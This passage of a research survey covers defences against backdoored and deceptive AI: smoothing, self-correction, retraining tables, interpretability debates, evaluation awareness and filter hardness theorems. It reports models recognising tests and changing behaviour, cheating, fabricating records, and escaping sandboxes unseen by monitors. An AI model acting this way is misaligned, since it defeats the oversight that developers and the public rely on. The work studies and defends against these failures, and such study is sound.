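If the correct labels follow no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs give no information about the correct label for $x$. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the buyer could then do about as well by ignoring the model and collecting a similar number of labelled examples. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that mitigation can't save much if it has to work for every distribution of inputs. The three families are therefore much narrower than the image classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues attacked, and nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs belong to any of them.

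### Averaging over nearby inputs

An earlier defence makes a weaker assumption about the correct function. In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed smoothing, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs. If a small change to a loan application flips the classifier's decision, averaging over many small changes should cancel the effect.

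Let $h$ be the supplied model, with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, and let $\tilde h$ be its average under normally distributed noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ input variables. Suppose that the inputs are uniformly distributed and that the correct output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{err}(\tilde h)\le\mathrm{err}(h)+2L\sigma\sqrt d,$$

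where $\mathrm{err}$ is the average distance from the correct output. The left-hand bound limits how much a trigger can change the output, and it holds for any model, however malicious its builder. The right-hand bound limits the loss of accuracy. It needs the assumptions about the correct function, although a buyer can also measure the loss directly.

Increasing $\sigma$ gives more protection against triggers but loosens the bound on the smoothed model's error. Suppose there are 10,000 variables, $L=0.001$, and the original model has an average error of 0.1. With $\sigma=1$, the smoothed model's error is at most 0.3, and a trigger that moves the input by 0.065 can change the output by at most 0.25. To give the same protection against a trigger that moves the input by 1, $\sigma$ must be about 15. The error bound then exceeds 3, which guarantees nothing because two outputs can never differ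 by more than 2.

The defender therefore needs to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a bigger trigger, and according to the 2022 paper, smoothing doesn't provide complete immunity.

Smoothing also fails when the model gives wrong answers to all the inputs near the one being checked. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives the example of a tax office that buys a fraud detector. The supplier might sell tax evaders a small change to their returns, such as a different way of writing their address, that makes the detector approve them. Smoothing could stop this. But the supplier might also make the detector approve anything filed by people on a secret list. Averaging over similar returns wouldn't help then, because the detector would wrongly approve those too. Self-correction avoids this problem because it queries the model at random points from the whole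 range of inputs, and the supplier can't corrupt many of those without a visible loss of accuracy.

### When mitigation also provides a detector

A defender who can correct the model's answer on $x$ can also compare the corrected answer with the original and flag $x$ when they differ. The self-correction example therefore also allows detection at runtime, even where inspecting the whole model is infeasible. A flag shows that the model made an error on $x$, but not whether anyone planted the error.

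In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) worked out how far this connection holds. In their setting, the trainer is honest, and an attacker looks for inputs on which the trained model fails. A detector must flag these inputs, while a mitigator must either flag them or answer them correctly, and may use some fresh data to do so. Neither may flag many ordinary inputs.

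A detector can always be turned into a mitigator, which returns the model's own answer unless the detector flags a problem. A mitigator can also be turned into a detector for classification, where each input has one correct label. If the mitigator's answers and the model's answers are both mostly right, they must mostly agree, so substantial disagreement is a reason for alarm. This second conversion can fail for generative tasks, where two good answers to the same input may have nothing in common.

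To prove that it does fail, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to an input at level $k$ is also an input at level $k+\sqrt k$ or higher, rounding the root down. A model trained on $K$ examples can handle inputs up to about level $K$. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model's answers back to it until the model fails. The attacker then encrypts the hard input, and a detector can't distinguish it from the encrypted inputs that are a normal part of the task. But the attacker can't get far beyond level $K$, because the model's answers don't go much higher, so a mitigator can handle the input after learning from roughly $\sqrt K$ more examples. If the model learned from a million examples, the mitigator needs only on the order of a thousand more.

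The proof assumes three advanced cryptographic tools: encryption that allows calculation on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and signatures that nobody can forge. It shows that mitigation can succeed in some cases where detection fails. But the task is artificial, and the mitigator relies on an honest trainer who can improve the model with trusted data. Gluch and Goldwasser don't extend the result to backdoors.

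Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient runtime detector can protect general circuits from backdoors if the attacker can obfuscate the circuit. This also rules out an efficient mitigator that recovers the original function's answer from the suspect circuit alone, because comparing that answer with the circuit's output would reveal when the backdoor was active. The 2024 theorems avoid this limit by assuming more about the correct function.

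### Intervening before and after training

A buyer who can't assume a convenient structure can try to prevent tampering or remove its effects with further training. The 2022 paper discusses cryptographic proofs that a supplier ran the agreed training algorithm. The buyer would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, or make sure they were generated properly, because the paper's white-box backdoors are planted by altering only those numbers. Producing such a proof takes the supplier considerably more work than training alone. The proof also offers little to a buyer who hires the supplier for its expertise, because they haven't agreed on an algorithm to verify.

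Further training on clean data takes fewer resources. Choudhary and colleagues tested it on their own backdoor, which sits in the final layers of each image classifier. They retrained those layers for 20 passes through 390 to 730 clean images. The success rate is the share of images containing the trigger that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Even the clean model has a success rate above zero, because the trigger sometimes works without a backdoor.

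| Dataset | Network | Success before retraining | Success after retraining | Success on the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | ConvNet | 99.5% | above 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 99.6% | above 99% | 18.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ConvNet | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
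| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ConvNet | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

Retraining brought the success rate close to or below the clean level in only two of the nine cases, but the classifiers' ordinary accuracy recovered quickly. The ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after a single pass, close to the 80.2% it had before the attack, while the backdoor kept working almost perfectly. A buyer who judged retraining by accuracy would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

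The backdoor's design suggests why retraining is unreliable. It responds to one hidden direction in the values that the final layers receive. Clean images have almost no component in that direction, so training on them barely changes the weights that respond to it. If the buyer knew that only the final layers could be affected, it could remove the backdoor by replacing those layers with new ones trained from scratch. But this depends on knowing which layers the attacker changed, and a different attack could alter the rest of the network.

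In the worst case, further training does nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can efficiently rebuild a neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. It stores its weights with enough redundancy that changing any single one has no effect on the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of changing that weight alone, so it leaves them all unchanged. A buyer would probably notice a network that never responds to training, and could refuse it. The paper leaves open whether white-box undetectable backdoors can also be made to survive training.

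Evidence on language models is similarly mixed. Safety training failed to remove the year-based trigger from Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing models. But when Mansurov and colleagues trained student models on text from backdoored teacher models, the students mostly did not inherit the backdoor. Training a new model on the old one's text may therefore work better than continuing to train the old one, at least against narrow triggers.

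### What deceptive language models would require

Self-correction would be an attractive defence against a deceptive model. The defender would reconstruct a response to the cue from the model's behaviour on prompts that look like training, so they would never need to trust the model's own response to the cue.

This works for some narrow tasks. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives the example of a program for addition and subtraction with a fixed modulus $n$, so that numbers wrap around after $n-1$. Instead of asking for $x+y$, the user picks a random $u$, asks for $x+u$ and $y-u$, then asks for the sum of the two results. A language model's modular arithmetic could be corrected the same way. But no one knows a comparable rule for writing secure code or giving honest advice, where the right response to one request would have to follow from the responses to random, unrelated requests. Rewording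 the request is not a substitute because every version may still contain the trigger, as with smoothing.

The model would also have to be unable to distinguish the random prompts from ordinary ones. In the theorems, each query is individually indistinguishable from a normal input, and the model is a fixed function without memory. A deployed agent's prompts might all include today's date, its earlier actions or the tools it can use. If any of these triggered the hidden behaviour, all the queries could go wrong together, and a vote would produce the wrong answer. The model must also be right on most ordinary inputs, which is hard to achieve on the difficult tasks where people most want to use advanced systems.

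The hardest requirement to meet is a trusted target. When a tax office buys a fraud detector, audits that the supplier doesn't control eventually establish which returns were fraudulent. Nobody has a comparable source of correct answers for everything a language model does. Human judges can supply some, but a deceptive model is most dangerous where they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

The definition of security has the same problem. It requires the mitigated model to be practically the same as one drawn from a clean distribution, and one of the paper's examples of a clean distribution is the models that an honest training algorithm produces. That is reasonable when the threat is a dishonest supplier. But if ordinary training can itself produce deceptive models, as it might when a developer relearns a suspect model from its outputs, a mitigator could meet the definition perfectly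 and still return a deceptive model.

Mitigation is therefore a proven alternative for some tasks with known structure, and a research direction for language models. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest extending their results by looking for broader families of self-correctable functions, and by using white-box access to find more sophisticated self-correction methods. The second approach would give researchers who study models' internals a task that doesn't depend on recognising deception. They would look for relations between a model's answers that let a defender check one answer against others or rebuild it from them. Someone would still have to establish that the correct answers obey those relations.

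## Fourth option: stop relying on the model's internals

A developer who doubts that anyone will learn to read a model's internals reliably could judge the model only by what it does. The developer would check its answers, test its behaviour, and filter its inputs and outputs. These methods have their own weaknesses, some of them cryptographic, even though theorems about white-box inspection might seem irrelevant when nobody has to interpret the weights.

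### "Not alone" and "not at all"

The usual argument for examining a model's internals is that a deceptive model can give whatever answers its testers want, but its computation would be much harder to fake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related argument about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. He argues that people can currently find jailbreaks only by trying prompts, but someone who could see inside the model might be able to block them all systematically.

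Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of how models compute their outputs. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he no longer expects it to detect deception with high reliability. He agrees that behavioural tests are deeply flawed, but thinks methods for reading internals are just as flawed. Networks store many features on top of one another, and the best tools for separating them leave errors. An auditor who finds no deception also has to show that the search didn't miss any, and it is unclear whether that would take understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%. Nanda's rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect either kind of method to meet it for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough.

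One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model might be enough, because the developer could run only the understood part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another reply was that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain.

Nanda concludes that developers can't rely on internals alone, but he argues against giving up on interpretability, partly because it can catch things that other methods miss. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and a poor internal detector misses 60%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of deceptive models get past both. If the detector catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, 10% still get through. A weak detector may therefore be worth running if it catches some of the models that the tests miss.

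His team has changed its work accordingly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda describes a move from complete reverse-engineering to methods that researchers can test on today's models. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes". In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he doesn't expect anything else to guarantee it either.

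Others come closer to dropping internals altogether. An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it", especially when the aim is to counter deceptive alignment. A commenter on Nanda's post says the field has put unreasonable emphasis on interpretability for years. The commenter adds that after catching a deceptive model, a laboratory may need to convince outsiders that the model is deceptive, or to use it safely, and that reading internals doesn't obviously help with either.

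These are good reasons to spend less on interpretability. Spending nothing would make sense only if internals added nothing to behavioural evidence, and the experiments don't support that. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe caught more of one agent's sabotage than an outside monitor did, although in AuditBench no internal tool did as well as the best black-box one.

Another commenter argues that internals may become more useful. Researchers have had success simply asking models about their hidden goals, but those were experimental models with little training in how to answer. Companies train their products heavily to sound friendly, which could make what those models say about themselves less reliable than their activations.

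### Checking the answer instead of the model

We can verify some answers without trusting the model. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step.

A formal proof that passes a checking program is no less valid if the model that wrote it is deceptive in every other respect, because any false step would make the check fail. A mathematician who relies on the result has to trust the checking program, the axioms, and the translation of the theorem into the formal language, but people can examine all three without knowing anything about the model.

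This works because the request has a formal specification, which states what counts as a correct answer precisely enough for a computer to check. Writing one takes care even for simple programs. Suppose a buyer asks for a program to sort lists and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The buyer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This completes the specification, because sorting involves nothing except lists.

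Most requests involve something outside the computer. A specification for secure code has to say which attackers the code must resist and what they can do, but an attacker may do something nobody listed. Good advice depends on the interests of the person who asked for it. In the vault example, the owner wants the diamond to stay where it is, but a computer can check only what the cameras record, so a thief who left a good fake would satisfy a specification about the pictures.

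Another obstacle is that harm may take time to appear. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. The harm might become clear only after the company had followed the plan.

A formal check also covers only the answer. If an agent with access to a laboratory's computers produces a valid proof, the proof is safe to use, but its validity gives no evidence of what else the agent did while looking for it.

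### Tests that the model recognises

When nobody can write a specification, developers usually test a model on many tasks and count how often it misbehaves. This assumes the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

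In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to an AISI figure cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how often the model decided that it was being evaluated, or how often it changed its behaviour as a result. It is also hard to interpret without the same figure for ordinary use, because a model that considered this just as often during real tasks would not be distinguishing them from tests.

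A study by OpenAI does make that comparison. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable real ones. The test measured whether a model respected warnings while it worked. Surprisingly, all six respected them less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

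The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate for each.

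Other evidence points the opposite way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment where cheating was possible. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if recognising a test can make a model look either better or worse than it is, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

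Evaluators could instead discard the episodes in which the model suspected a test. If it suspected one in 96% of 1,000 episodes, 40 would remain. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour would be about 7%. Those 40 episodes might also be unusually simple.

A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. A tester who relied on the model's remarks would have discarded very few of the affected episodes.

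Access to a model's internals can help investigate test awareness. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could separate test prompts from real ones. Anthropic goes further and looks for signs that awareness influenced the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an audit, and a judge scores the evidence. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the judge found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Even so, a laboratory without white-box tools could not have obtained the 43% figure.

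White-box tools may also reduce the problem. In a talk on his team's pivot, Nanda mentions Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where steering the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Testers who don't use internals have to make their tests more realistic instead. OpenAI does this by replaying real conversations, but finds that small inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal that the model is being tested.

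Nanda's preferred behavioural method is to read a model's written reasoning. This too is becoming less dependable, because models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and so can leave more of a plan out of the text. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed this only for problems that would take up to about six minutes.

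Monitoring actions alone has similar limits. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all episodes. The researchers asked for the escapes and switched off the model's safeguards, so these figures measure ability. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

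Behavioural testing still finds problems. OpenAI's auditor agents, which search for ways to make a model misbehave, have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. But developers who train a model on such failures may only teach it to avoid getting caught. In the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

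### Filters outside the model

Ignoring the model's internals doesn't avoid the hardness results. A white-box detector can run the model without inspecting its weights, so it can do anything a black-box detector can. A theorem that no efficient white-box detector can perform some task therefore also rules out every efficient black-box detector for that task. Methods that don't use internals can do better only on a different task, such as checking a proof.

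Ball and colleagues prove further limits for filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's prompts or responses. Their main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set, moderately large amount of computing. The classic candidate requires repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't have the primes must do the squarings one after another.

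According to the theorem about prompts, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish the two sources. This holds even if the model and the user share no secret.

This theorem depends on the speed gap, so a developer could avoid it by giving the filter as much computing time as the model. But developers keep filters small because a large one adds delay and cost to every request. Ball and colleagues note that the largest Llama Guard 4, a widely used filter, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models such filters protect.

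The theorem about responses holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For every model $M$ and every prompt $x$, there is another model $M'$, about as fast as $M$, and a measure of harm such that every response of $M'$ to a harmful prompt counts as harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish these responses from the ones $M$ gives to $x$. The measure of harm can take much longer to evaluate than the filter takes to run, much as the effects of a business plan may take years to appear. If harm were easy to recognise in a response, a filter could check for it, so the theorem does not rule out checking formal proofs.

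A mitigation filter can edit a prompt as well as reject it. The limit on such filters depends on watermarks, hidden marks that let a company prove that a text came from its model. If a suitable watermark survives every edit of a certain kind, then some model and source of prompts will still produce harmful output after an efficient filter makes edits of that kind. A filter could avoid this limit by rewriting the prompt heavily enough to remove any watermark, but it might also lose the user's request. The mitigators that provably remove backdoors are not a counterexample, because they rely on known structure in the correct answers.

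All three theorems show that bad models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Ball and colleagues call their model's behaviour stylised. They argue that an outside body without access to the weights needs a filter that works for every model, so one bad model is enough to defeat it. This argument is strong when a regulator supervises a company it doesn't trust, but weaker when a developer filters its own model. The theorem about responses is further from practice because its measure of harm is chosen to suit the attacker, whereas nobody can choose the real consequences of a plan this way.

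Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that auditors should have access to models' internals. Access would free auditors from the limits on outside filters but would not guarantee success, because Christiano and colleagues' theorem about obfuscated circuits applies to detectors with access to the model's weights.

### If nobody can tell the mechanisms apart

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without relying on cryptography. His Fermat example raised the possibility that a model could predict a good picture for either of two reasons, with no efficient way to tell which. He argues that this would be a problem for almost every approach to alignment, not just for anomaly detectors.

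Interpretability is useful when a procedure for recognising tampering exists but no reward would lead training to it. If no efficient procedure exists, interpretability would fail. Even a researcher who had followed every step of the model's calculation could not tell whether it favoured a plan because the plan protected the diamond or because the plan fooled the cameras.

Debate runs into the same problem, because the two sides would have to argue about what an opaque predictor's output means. Recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to judge another system's work and then train it on those judgments, might do better. But the people and their assistants would have to protect the cameras from a system that plans with opaque predictors, without being able to use such predictors safely themselves. Christiano finds it very plausible that they could protect the cameras, but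 regards this as an additional assumption about the world.

He applies the same reasoning to research on how training shapes a model's habits and values. If planning with a learned predictor is an effective way to make decisions, developers will build systems that do it, or training will produce systems that do it internally. Either way, someone has to deal with plans that look good for the wrong reason.

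All of these approaches would therefore need some further fact about tampering, beyond its being a different mechanism from success. One reader went further and argued that safety is possible only if an efficient test for tampering exists, whether or not such tests exist for mechanisms in general. The reader therefore hoped to find something special about tampering that such a test could use. Christiano suggests three candidates:

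| Proposed fact | What has to be true | Does it involve the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling the sensors is harder than doing the task | Defenders can keep a physical advantage | No |
| Nobody can fool the sensors without trying | The system that proposes plans can tell tampering from honest work | Yes, to recognise the attempt |
| The model knows what is going on | Someone can define this knowledge and check for it | Possibly |

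### Sensors that are harder to fool than the task is to do

If protecting the diamond takes less effort than faking its picture on every camera, a planner looking for an easy success will protect it. Developers could install many overlapping sensors and pay people to attack them. They would only need to determine afterward whether a given record of actions and observations might be the result of tampering, and they could reject anything suspicious. The sensors wouldn't have to detect every rebellion by AI systems. Many of the most worrying plans involve building another agent to do the tampering, so supervisors could watch for that step in particular.

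One reader proposed using cryptography for the defence. A tag inside the diamond would hold a secret and continually prove this to the camera without revealing the secret. A thief would have to extract the secret, or reroute the signal, in the instant between two frames. The reader was unsure whether the idea would extend beyond the diamond example to cases much more like the real problem.

Christiano worries that this approach depends on what the model has learned to treat as a sensor reading. If the model treats whatever is stored in a data centre as the reading, a successful takeover can rewrite all the readings, and no amount of extra hardware will help. He is also frightened by a world in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power prevents them. A mistaken assumption or a sudden shock could upset that balance.

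### Tampering that requires trying

A weaker goal is to make the sensors good enough that only deliberate tampering could fool them. Whatever proposes the plans would then have to distinguish tampering from honest work, even if the predictor could not. Christiano regards this as the main obstacle.

A simple objection is that building an agent and telling it to tamper is one short action, so it always has some chance of happening by accident, however good the sensors are. Christiano replies that the new agent would still have to tamper deliberately, so a detector would still have a deliberate process to recognise. He expects the approach to work with outside agents if and only if it works without them.

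### Models that know what is going on

The last proposal is motivated by how strange a model like the Fermat test would be. If a model can't distinguish people from convincing pictures of people, it barely has the concept of a person. Developers could try to define knowledge formally, design a detector that works whenever the model knows about the tampering, and then verify that the model knows enough.

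Christiano sketches two ways to do the verification. Developers could look for a mechanical understanding of how the parts of the world interact, and try to prove that a model with this understanding can't be in the position of the Fermat test. He suspects that primality may allow such cases only because being prime has little internal structure. Alternatively, developers could define knowledge by the ability to answer questions honestly, and monitor how hard it is to get honest answers from each new model. If it became harder, that would be a warning that the assumption was failing.

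A reader doubted such a check would work in practice. A model trained on an incoherent concept will still learn some concept that improves its scores, so developers could see good answers to their questions and wrongly conclude that the model understood what they meant.
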